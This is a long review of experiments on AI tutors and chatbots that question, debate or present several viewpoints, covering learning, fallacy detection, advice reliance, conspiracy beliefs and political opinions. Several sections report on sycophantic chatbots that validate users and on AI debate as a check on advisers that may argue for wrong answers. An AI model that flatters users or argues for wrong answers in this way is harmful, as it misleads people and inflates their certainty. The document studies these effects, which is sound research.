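For the remaining study, Degen planned to randomly assign about 80 student biology teachers from two courses in Kassel, Germany, to a Socratic tutor or a chatbot without teaching instructions. Sixty-five took part, 36 with the tutor and 29 with the ordinary chatbot. The groups were similar in age, gender and stage of study. In each session, students read a text, wrote a research question about it, and improved the question with the AI.

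*AI-mediated instructional guidance* (Degen, 2026) found that research questions improved in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. The data did not support Degen's prediction that the ordinary chatbot would do better at this stage. The results on a new topic are unclear. According to the summary, transfer "likewise" showed a clear advantage, but the result just before it was no difference, so the word "no" is probably missing.

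Students who used the Socratic tutor reported more reflection and independent thinking. *Beyond Automation* (Degen and Asanov, 2025), the first account of the experiment, used these reports to challenge the fear that AI erodes people's skills. But people can feel that they have reflected more without getting better at the task, and the ratings of the students' research questions are consistent with that.

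The experiment was also small and brief. The data released as *Using Socratic AI to Support Research Question Development Among Pre-Service Biology Teachers* (2026) contain 123 session records from the 65 students, an average of fewer than two each, and Degen describes the work there as a feasibility study. If each student is counted once, groups of this size would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the experiment would probably have missed a benefit as large as that of the tutor for fence problems.

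### Why questions might work in one experiment and fail in another

Asher and colleagues attribute their result to *mastery experiences*, in which someone struggles with a task and then succeeds at it. In their account, people who attempt a problem, make a mistake and get feedback then try again until they solve it. Succeeding teaches them the skill and also shows them that they can do it. The explanation groups saw their mistakes corrected but never had the chance to correct them themselves, which would explain why tutoring felt less frustrating even though it took twice as long.

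Within the tutored group, each mistake a person corrected, rather than left uncorrected, was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the practised problems. That fits the account, but quick learners would correct more mistakes and score higher anyway. Unlike the written explanations, the tutor also let people retry, split the problem into smaller ones, responded to their particular mistake and praised them warmly. Any of these differences could have produced the gain.

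If this account is right, a tutor should add little when problems are easy enough to solve alone or when even the smaller questions are too hard. But, as with the assistance dilemma, these predictions are hard to refute unless researchers measure what people know and predict who will benefit before the tutoring starts.

Attempting a problem before getting any help may matter. Asher and colleagues argue that people can skip the practice they learn from if a tutor lets them ask for help first. This would help explain why free access to a chatbot can harm learning, as Bastani and colleagues found in a school trial. It cannot explain why the tutor beat the written explanations in the fence experiment, because all four groups had to try first. Degen's students also wrote their own research question before either chatbot responded. If much of the benefit comes from making an attempt, as VanLehn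 and colleagues' physics experiments suggest, two groups that both make one should get fairly similar results.

Who starts the conversation may also matter. The fence tutor stepped in after every mistake, whereas most chatbots wait for a request. Pupils in a school trial of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo seldom used it, even in sessions where they made mistakes. People who don't realise they have misunderstood something have no reason to ask about it.

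*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) provides some related evidence from 148 university students learning to write mathematical proofs. Their system included an ordinary chatbot and a tool that reviewed their own proofs. Students who had access to the system earlier did better on homework but not on exams. Heavier use of the chatbot was associated with lower exam scores, while use of the review tool was not. Less confident students used both tools more, so a preference for the chatbot among struggling students does not fully explain the difference. The finding is still a correlation, and students may have turned to the chatbot when they were most lost.

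The kind of test explains more of the pattern, because people mostly improved at what the conversation had made them practise. The fence tutor raised scores on problems like those people had worked through, but not on other problems. Calculus learners who wrote explanations got better at writing them but did not choose more correct answers. Pupils who discussed scientific arguments got better at scientific argument. In the nuclear safety experiment, most of the test was on facts, and people whose chatbot supplied facts scored highest. Degen's study is an exception, since students practised writing research questions but the Socratic group wrote no better ones. However, the study could have missed a moderate gain.

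*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI tutors and finds that they can improve learning, depending on how the teaching is structured, how much students engage and how researchers measure the result. Many studies assess the quality of the tutoring, but far fewer measure what people learn, and there is especially little evidence on whether they can apply it to new tasks or still do well on later tests.

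A follow-up to the fence experiment could settle much of this. Everyone would practise for the same 13 minutes, with one group using the Socratic tutor, another retrying each problem without a tutor until they got it right, and a third reading explanations and moving on to new problems. A few weeks later, all three groups would take a test that included unfamiliar problems. Asher and colleagues also suggest comparing the AI's questions with ones written in advance for common mistakes. Their tutor cost about 12 cents per person, which would add up across millions of students, while a "try again" button costs almost nothing.

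## Experiments on judgement and belief with a questioning assistant

Fence problems and physics questions have right answers that a tutor can lead people towards. In everyday life, people also have to judge whether an argument is sound, whether a news story is real and whether to follow advice. An AI's questions have helped people notice flawed arguments while the questions were on the screen, but there is no good evidence yet that people keep this skill afterwards. When an AI changes people's minds about a false belief, it seems to do so mainly through the evidence it gives them.

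### Spotting a flawed argument

In an early experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned an AI's explanations into questions. They asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given. They compared giving participants no help, an AI system's explanation of its verdict on the reasoning, and similar information phrased as a question.

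Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, shows one of the items, a statement that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity. The reason given is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The system asks whether the failure of one British bill means that no other government action could succeed. Each statement came with a single scripted question like this. Participants did not discuss it with the system, so the questioning was much simpler than the fence tutor's.

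MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that people recognised flawed statements more accurately with the questions than with explanations or no help, and that the questions also made them more eager to check other sources. The advantage over explanations is striking because the system was always correct, so anyone who accepted its explanations would have got every answer right. Some people evidently didn't accept them, and the questions may have led more people to examine the argument themselves.

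But the question also points to the flaw. Once someone asks whether one bill's failure rules out every other policy, the answer is fairly obvious. People could see the question while they judged the statement, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice the same flaw in the next argument they read without that help.

Danry and colleagues report the gain only for flawed statements, and people can get better at rejecting those just by becoming more suspicious. Suppose someone judges 10 flawed and 10 valid statements, and rejects 5 of the flawed ones and 2 of the valid ones. If a doubtful-sounding question makes them reject 2 more of each, their accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on flawed statements but falls from 80% to 60% on valid ones, so they still judge 13 of the 20 correctly.

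The question in the Equality Bill item helps a reader see that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it may also leave them believing that Britain repealed the law. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place.

Outside an experiment, an assistant will sometimes question a sound argument. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that looks for fallacies in online comments, then suggests questions to consider and searches to run. Its language model detected fallacies with an average accuracy of 84%. Suppose it is equally accurate on sound and fallacious comments, and 20 comments in 100 contain a fallacy. The extension would flag about 17 of the fallacious comments and 13 of the 80 sound ones. Readers who treated every question as a sign of a flaw would be wrong about more than 40% of the flagged comments. They might also assume that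 unflagged comments are true, a side effect the paper warns about.

A tutor could instead teach people to find flaws on their own. Shi, Wang and colleagues built one called LFTutor, described in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026). For example, suppose someone argues that a politician is unfit for office because his friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor splits this into a claim (the politician is unfit), the grounds (the friend's scandals) and the warrant, an unstated assumption that connects them (a friend's conduct reflects on the politician). It asks for evidence if the person has given none, and asks about the warrant if it is missing or unclear. Once the person has made a complete but faulty argument, LFTutor responds with a counterargument.

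GPT-4o with simple instructions was poor at arguing back. In conversations with simulated students, it held its position 9% of the time, compared with 88% for LFTutor, a tutor running on the same model. Shi and colleagues then had 20 people debate both tutors about passages from American presidential debates. The participants argued less consistently than the simulated students and sometimes appealed to emotion, complaining that the tutor didn't care about their opinion. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the simpler tutor's at 3.35.

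The researchers did not test whether people got better at spotting fallacies after using LFTutor. Improvement alone would not show that the questions helped, because LFTutor also explains and refutes. To show that, researchers would need to find that people improved more with LFTutor than with a tutor that only explains and refutes.

### Deciding whether to follow an AI's advice

An assistant can also ask people to reconsider its advice, which might stop them from accepting bad suggestions. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested this with 108 people choosing meals suitable for managing diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and again with one of six kinds of extra support. Eighteen people got AI-generated questions about the suggestion, while others got support such as a written explanation or the AI's confidence level.

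The AI was right 78% of the time, and people were poor at telling when it was wrong. They all chose an answer before seeing the AI's. When they had chosen correctly and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they had chosen wrongly and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 200 of 481 cases (42%), so they gave way to bad advice about as often as to good advice. Answering first gave them little protection against the AI's mistakes here, though it may help people learn.

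The questions did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.302), and people who got them reported less trust and comfort than people who got written explanations (p = 0.024). They also rated the questions lower for ease and usefulness, with an average score of 3.9 compared with 5.4 for explanations.

Some of the paper's other results on trust are inconsistent. According to the text, trust fell significantly among people who got questions (p = 0.032), but the table gives that p-value for people who saw a chart of past performance. For people who got questions, the table shows a smaller fall that was not statistically significant (p = 0.100).

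Lower trust can be reasonable when the AI is wrong more than a fifth of the time. One participant complained that the AI kept detecting pizza on a plate that had none. It matters more whether the questions helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Chen and colleagues report in one passage that they did and in another that they had the opposite effect, and 18 people are too few to settle it. The questions also came after people had answered twice, when many had probably made up their minds. Microsoft recommends questions as a way to make people rely less on an AI's mistakes, but this experiment gives more support to its warning that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them with their actual users.

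### Admitting that one might be wrong

Questions might also change how people think about their own opinions in general. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tried to increase intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. They randomly assigned 400 American adults to a 12-minute chat with GPT-4.1 about intellectual humility, or to a chat of similar length about pets, firefighters or health care.

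The humility chat had three four-minute stages. People explained the idea in their own words, then applied it to particular situations, then came up with examples from their own experience or imagination. In each message, the AI commented briefly on what the person had said and asked one open question about it. The chat therefore combined questions with a good deal of teaching.

Before and after the chat, people rated their agreement with six statements, such as "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating rose by 0.26 points in the humility group and 0.07 in the control group, a difference of 0.19 points. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.19.

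Mahjabin and Baten report a standardised difference (*g*) of 0.46 straight after the chat and 0.41 two weeks later. They appear to have divided the 0.19-point difference by the SD of people's *changes* in score, which is small because most people changed little. Dividing by the SD of scores before the chat gives 0.19 ÷ 0.76 = 0.25 SD, which is easier to compare with the fence tutor's 0.24 SD. The difference in points was the same at both times, so the fall in *g* does not mean that the effect faded.

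It is less clear what changed. The six statements closely match what Mahjabin and Baten instructed the AI to teach: awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, openness to opposing views and willingness to revise beliefs. People could have learned what a humble person would say and rated themselves accordingly, without becoming more willing to change their minds in an argument.

Mahjabin and Baten defend the questionnaire by pointing out that people who score higher on such measures also tend to seek out information and acknowledge the limits of what they know. That is a good reason to use it to compare people who have had no training, but the link may not hold for people who have just spent 12 minutes discussing the ideas behind the questionnaire.

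The control group talked about something unrelated, so the experiment shows that the chat as a whole raised scores, but not that the questions did. A short article about intellectual humility might have worked as well, though earlier attempts to teach intellectual humility, including a five-week philosophy course, had little or no success. Mahjabin and Baten acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the staged teaching.

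### What a month of AI fact-checking taught

An assistant can also do the opposite, telling people the right answer and arguing for it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that did this with news headlines, following 67 people for a month. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, people judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed each one with the chatbot, which searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without the chatbot.

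Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

Rani and colleagues had no control group doing the same tasks without a chatbot, so this fall in accuracy may not reflect a loss of skill. They suggest that fatigue, or relying on the AI earlier in the same session, may explain some of it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a smaller fall that chance could explain.

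The results therefore suggest that three sessions of hearing the right answer, with reasons, did little to help people find it themselves, but they don't establish that the chatbot made people worse at doing so. Yet by the end of the month, 18 of the 67 participants had gone from doubting the AI to saying that it was teaching them.

The chatbot sometimes asked questions too. Rani and colleagues had a language model label the chatbot's strategies in each conversation, then checked which ones correlated with higher accuracy on fake items. Guided questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). This is consistent with questions slowing people down at first but teaching them more.

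However, guided questions correlated even more strongly with accuracy before the conversation (0.46), which the conversation can't have improved. Rani and colleagues suggest that questions in earlier sessions may have helped people in later ones. It is also plausible that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes, because it had less to correct.

Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers looked at up to 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, so around three of the 63 correlations could be statistically significant even if no strategy made any difference. The correlation between guided questions and later accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.047). Not all kinds of question were associated with better results, since people tended to do much worse after the chatbot asked how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42). These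 correlations are a good reason to run an experiment on guided questions, but they are weak evidence that such questions work.

### Whether questions could replace evidence

Rani and colleagues modelled their chatbot on an earlier one that reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 American adults, on why that method works. People described a conspiracy theory they believed, explained what had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, responding to their reasons. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

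| What people experienced | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Dialogue presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI's aim of persuading them disclosed | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
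| One message from the AI, with no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, taking away facts and reasoned argument reduced the effect by about two thirds. Nothing else made a detectable difference, but the groups were too small to reliably detect differences of less than 6 or 7 points. In the second experiment, a single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, so most of the benefit did not depend on back-and-forth.

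Facts matter so much partly because an assistant that only asks questions can't supply them. For example, some people think NASA faked the moon landings because the flag in the photographs seems to wave, although there is no air on the moon. The AI pointed out that a horizontal rod along the top held the flag out. An assistant could ask what else might keep a flag from hanging down, but someone who has never heard of the rod may not think of it, even if their reasoning is sensible given what they know. An answer that set out the case for and against could supply the missing fact. The Equality Bill argument is different, because a reader who knows nothing about British law can still see that the conclusion doesn't follow.

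Costello and colleagues did not test an assistant that only asked questions. Their version without facts mostly used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, so its weak results don't show that questions would fail. They also had a language model look for 16 strategies in the AI's messages, including Socratic questioning. Questioning tended to appear alongside friendly strategies such as building rapport, and the AI's use of this group of strategies was unrelated to how far belief fell. This is only indirect evidence about questioning, which was a small part of the group.

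Another comparison comes closer to testing a question by itself. Most people rated their belief after writing about what had convinced them, but one group rated it beforehand. That group averaged 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking believers for their evidence therefore doesn't seem to weaken their belief much. But these people only had to support the theory, not look for gaps in it. Asking what they would expect to see if the theory were false might weaken belief more, since considering the opposite reduced bias in Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiments.

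Questions might also prepare people to listen to evidence. In one of the original conspiracy experiments, the AI's arguments had a larger effect on people who scored higher for open-minded thinking, by about 3.7 points per standard deviation. If Mahjabin and Baten's dialogue makes people more open to revising their beliefs, it could make later evidence more persuasive. The link is uncertain because the researchers measured open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, and by then people who had changed their minds may have come to see themselves as more open-minded.

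### Which judgements questions have improved

In these experiments, questions clearly improved only people's judgement of whether a short argument was flawed, and only while they could see the question. It isn't known how questions affect people's ability to spot fallacies or fake news by themselves. A later test without the assistant would need to include sound arguments and real news, so that people couldn't do better just by doubting everything.

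These experiments also provide little evidence about personal decisions that have no single right answer, such as whether to pay off a loan or invest. The meal choices came closest to a practical decision, but the researchers could mark each one right or wrong. When a choice depends on how much risk someone will accept, asking them about it could help in a way that evidence can't, because only they know the answer.

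## Experiments with assistants that present several viewpoints

An assistant that presents both sides of a question could help a user for several reasons. Suppose a user believes that a supplement prevents colds, and the assistant gives the case for and against. The user sees two positions side by side (balance), finds that one conflicts with their own (contradiction), and may learn about large trials that found no benefit (evidence). An assistant could also supply these separately. It could disagree without offering any facts, or report the trials without arguing for a position.

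Most experiments change at least two factors at once. So far, they suggest that people benefit most from evidence that the AI has not selected to suit their opinion, and that hearing both sides gives some protection when the AI is wrong. There is little evidence that hearing both sides works better than getting one answer from an AI that is usually right.

### An argument for each answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave each of 192 people four difficult questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People guessed alone, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer with a probability. Before the discussion, half of them read two arguments written by an AI, one for each answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when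 asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

People who read both arguments got 73% of their final answers right, compared with 69% for the others. Chance could easily explain that difference. Someone who always accepted the model's own answers would have got 75% right.

The arguments made people follow the model less. On average, someone who began undecided would have ended about 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% with them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001), and they did not seem to lose accuracy when it was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

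The same people had significantly worse Brier scores, which combine accuracy with confidence. Recchia and colleagues' explanation is that the other group mostly trusted the model, which was right three times out of four, so doubting it was often a mistake.

People sometimes reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of 72 such conversations, they didn't have to work it out themselves, because the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer by asking questions in different ways. That may be harder with a newer model whose mistakes are consistent.

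A second experiment tested questions instead of opposing arguments. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Half of the freelancers got a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

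### Two AIs debating, or one adviser

In an AI debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to check AIs that know more than they do. Studies usually compare it with a single adviser that argues for whichever answer the researchers assign it, right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more with a single adviser when it ran on a stronger model, and became less accurate as a result.

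In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) compared a debate between two AIs with advice from one AI, using participants with strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Each person first judged a claim alone, then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and could question the AIs during these rounds. The AIs could cite scientific sources. The lone adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

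| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

People with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. For sceptics the advantage was 4.7 points, which chance could explain (p = 0.2). The debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but the advantage differed between them because the single adviser harmed the accuracy of people with mainstream views more. They gave up a correct answer in 23% of their sessions with the single adviser, compared with 9% of their debates.

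Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after one adviser. People who heard one adviser therefore did worse on average than if they had given every answer a probability of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

This comparison suits the purpose of catching an AI that may be deceiving people. It says less about everyday assistants, which are right more than half the time. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for sessions in which the lone adviser was right and wrong, and combining them gives a final accuracy of about 84% when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. If people responded to a more reliable adviser in the same way, one that was right 70% of the time would match the debate:

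0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%

With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people would reach about 79% accuracy, well above their accuracy with debate. This comparison is only rough, because debate might also improve with stronger models. But it is consistent with Recchia and colleagues' result that a second argument helps most when the first is often wrong.

The design also can't show why debate worked. The debate judges saw two sides and heard each debater attack the other. They also always heard someone present the evidence for the correct answer, while people with a lone adviser heard it only about half the time. A single assistant that reported the evidence on both sides might have helped just as much.

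### Why people need examples that don't fit their guess

A number puzzle makes it easier to separate evidence from contradiction. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sequences. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and tested it with 8-10-12. Wason told them that this sequence fitted the rule, but the rule was any three increasing numbers. To discover that their guess was too narrow, people had to try a sequence that didn't fit it, such as 1-2-3. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, although 21 eventually found it.

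Testing examples that fit a guess is often sensible. It fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, because every such example also fits the rule.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a version of the puzzle in which the rule was that all three numbers were even. People saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence, then did the same for two more sequences from GPT-5.1. The researchers randomly varied how GPT-5.1 chose those sequences.

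| How the AI behaved | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Was told to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Had no instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% |

People with the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose AI was instructed to confirm their guesses. Their confidence also rose by 5.4 points out of 100, while the confidence of people who saw random sequences fell by 56.8 points. The random group had the most dropouts, with about a sixth leaving before the final rating. Counting all of them as failures would put that group's success rate at about 25%, still four times that of the ordinary chatbot group.

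Batista and Griffiths show that an AI like this can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the puzzle uses only numbers up to 20. Eight sequences fit "even numbers that go up by two", while 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 fit "three even numbers". If the AI drew at random from the sequences that fit the rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 8 under the first rule and 1 in 1,000 under the second, so seeing it would favour the first rule by 125 to 1. But if the AI picked 8-10-12 because the person had guessed the first rule, it is no evidence for either rule. A random sequence such as 14-6-20 would rule out the guess immediately.

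They also prove a more general result. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability a person gives to each possible rule *h* after seeing 2-4-6. Suppose people guess rules in proportion to these probabilities, the AI replies with an example *d* that the guessed rule would produce, and people then revise their beliefs with Bayes' rule, taking the example at face value. Averaged over all the guesses and examples,

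average of *p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*h*)

So if 10% of people start out guessing the true rule, about 10% will still guess it however many of these examples they see, but each person will become surer of their own guess. With unbiased examples, beliefs move towards the truth.

Random sequences led about twice as many people to the rule as contradicting sequences did, even though both can prove a guess wrong. This is the most useful result for assistants that present several viewpoints. A likely reason for the gap is that an example chosen only to disprove one guess can still fit similar guesses. The sequence 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by two" but fits "goes up by equal steps". Contradicting sequences did not do significantly better than confirming ones (p = 0.14), although the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

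The random sequences reflected the true rule, rather than giving equal numbers of examples for and against the guess. Similarly, an answer that avoids false balance reflects the strength of the evidence on each side.

The puzzle took most people about five minutes, and nobody had a reason to care about the answer. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the results may differ for political and social beliefs.

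### Chatbots that agree, oppose or give both sides

On questions without a right answer, researchers have mostly measured how far people's opinions move. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students each discuss with one of three GPT-3.5 chatbots whether economic growth can help protect the environment. The balanced chatbot answered every point with an argument for it and an argument against it, the opposing one always disagreed, and the reinforcing one always agreed.

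After the chat, 59% of students with the opposing chatbot had changed their position, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the reinforcing one. Only the difference between opposing and balanced was statistically significant in the main analysis. Going from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. Many of the students probably had no firm view to begin with, since a third of those whose chatbot only agreed with them still changed position. The balanced chatbot seems to have produced no more changes than the reinforcing one.

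Song and colleagues interpret the larger shift as a sign of openness to revising one's views. It could equally show that people give way when they hear only one side. Someone who hears five arguments against their view and none for it has a reason to move away from it, whether or not it was sound. The opposing chatbot contradicted people more than the balanced one did and gave them a more lopsided set of arguments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of contradiction from the effect of one-sidedness.

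People trusted the opposing chatbot least, rating it 4.56 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 for the reinforcing chatbot and 5.49 for the balanced one. The balanced chatbot's high rating fits research on news chatbots that Dolan (2026) describes in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three larger experiments on American politics, with 3,285 participants in all. The experiments compared chatbots that agreed with users to chatbots that challenged them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions.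 The rest talked about cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than the conversation about pets did, and the challenging chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeing chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but they came from one short conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement from AI also made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict.

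GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase the extremity of people's opinions, a better result than the ordinary chatbot's in the number puzzle. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Rathje and colleagues measured opinions on gun control, which people had held long before the experiment, while the puzzle concerned guesses people had made about a minute earlier. The experiments also used different models.

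People enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and chose them more often. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although both kinds had instructions to take a side. A user's impression that an assistant is fair is therefore poor evidence that it presents both sides.

Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that agree with users can make their opinions more extreme or more certain, and that chatbots that challenge users can have the opposite effect. However, a less extreme or less certain opinion isn't always better reasoned.

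Braden Hall and William Hart came a little closer to measuring reasoning in a 2026 experiment in which 438 people discussed their own relationship problems with a chatbot. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, an article in Korean, that people whose chatbot challenged them wrote longer replies, developed their thoughts further and felt they had learned more. People whose chatbot validated them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. The longer replies suggest more effort, but people who face an objection have more to answer, and a longer defence of a view isn't necessarily better.

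### Disagreement with and without facts

Rathje and colleagues' third experiment tested the effect of a chatbot's facts separately from the effect of its validation or disagreement. Some chatbots gave facts to support their side, and others only validated or disagreed with the user. Among people who talked with the fact-giving chatbots, those whose chatbot agreed with them ended up with more extreme attitudes than those whose chatbot challenged them. There was no such difference among people whose chatbots gave no facts. People's enjoyment depended mostly on whether the chatbot validated them.

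Contradiction alone therefore seems to do little to weaken a political opinion. Costello and colleagues found something similar with conspiracy theories, where the AI's effect fell by about two thirds when it had to argue without facts. In a one-sided conversation, the harm comes from choosing facts to suit what the user already thinks, even if they are all true, just as every sequence in the number puzzle fitted the rule.

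An assistant can also change people's choices by framing the same facts differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate budget information. One stayed neutral, one framed the information to favour higher spending, and one framed it to favour lower spending, for instance by pointing to what schools and hospitals could do with the money. People's preferences moved towards the framing they had heard.

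That isn't a mistake, since how much defence matters compared with schools is a question of value. But it means an answer can report the evidence evenly and still push people towards one side. For questions like this, an answer with several viewpoints would have to present several sets of priorities as well as the facts.

Wise and colleagues also report that some people hardened their position when the framing clashed with their values. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. These shares would be good evidence of backlash only if clearly fewer people with the same politics moved in the same direction after using the neutral chatbot. Guess and Coppock's experiments showed that such figures can mislead without a comparison. Another 178 people started the study but did not finish it or failed to meet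 its requirements, so the results would omit anyone who left because the chatbot annoyed them.

How people react to contradiction may also depend on whether they think it comes from a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. When people thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. When people were told that the AI was open to persuasion, they argued more, and the advantage of presenting itself as an AI shrank.

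Users may therefore resist disagreement from an assistant less than they would from a friend. That is useful if the assistant is right, but arguing back makes people come up with reasons, which is the kind of effort that questioning assistants are meant to encourage. Someone who quietly accepts an objection does less of it. Telling users that the assistant can change its mind might get them to test its arguments harder, but also make them more defensive.

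### Devil's advocates

A *devil's advocate* argues against whatever someone proposes, to expose its weaknesses. Mill would probably have doubted the value of this, since he wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot had this problem. It always argued against the user, so it switched sides whenever the user did. One participant found it unreliable because it adopted their opinion after a single challenge, and others found it pushy.

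Song and colleagues also review earlier work on these systems. In a study by Tanprasert and colleagues, a chatbot that argued persuasively led people to reflect more on their own views, while one that argued to win led them to strengthen their counterarguments. Some users thought the chatbots were arguing for the sake of it. In group decisions, AI devil's advocates have helped people with minority opinions be heard and feel safer speaking up. Those are good reasons to try one in a meeting, but neither result shows that the group reached a better decision.

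Song and colleagues suggest using several chatbots, each with a fixed position, instead of one assistant that keeps changing sides. The exchange would then be more like a debate than a series of contradictions, and the user would hear arguments both for and against their own view.

### After the conversation

In the experiments where questions had right answers, researchers scored people on the same question they had just discussed with the AI, so the scores measure how well people did with its help. Recchia and colleagues also tested everyone's numeracy and logic at the end, but they used those scores to see which people had done well with the AI, and found only weak links. No participants had to judge a new COVID-19 claim after watching a debate, or solve a new number puzzle without the AI.

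After the chatbot conversations, Song and colleagues had each student discuss the same topic with a research assistant who disagreed with them and followed a script. Students who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of their exchanges, compared with 39% for the balanced chatbot and 31% for the opposing one. When students described this discussion partner afterwards, those from the opposing group tended to mention the quality of the partner's reasoning, while the others more often mentioned friendliness. The opposing chatbot may have drawn students' attention to arguments, but the researchers did not score the quality of the students' own arguments.

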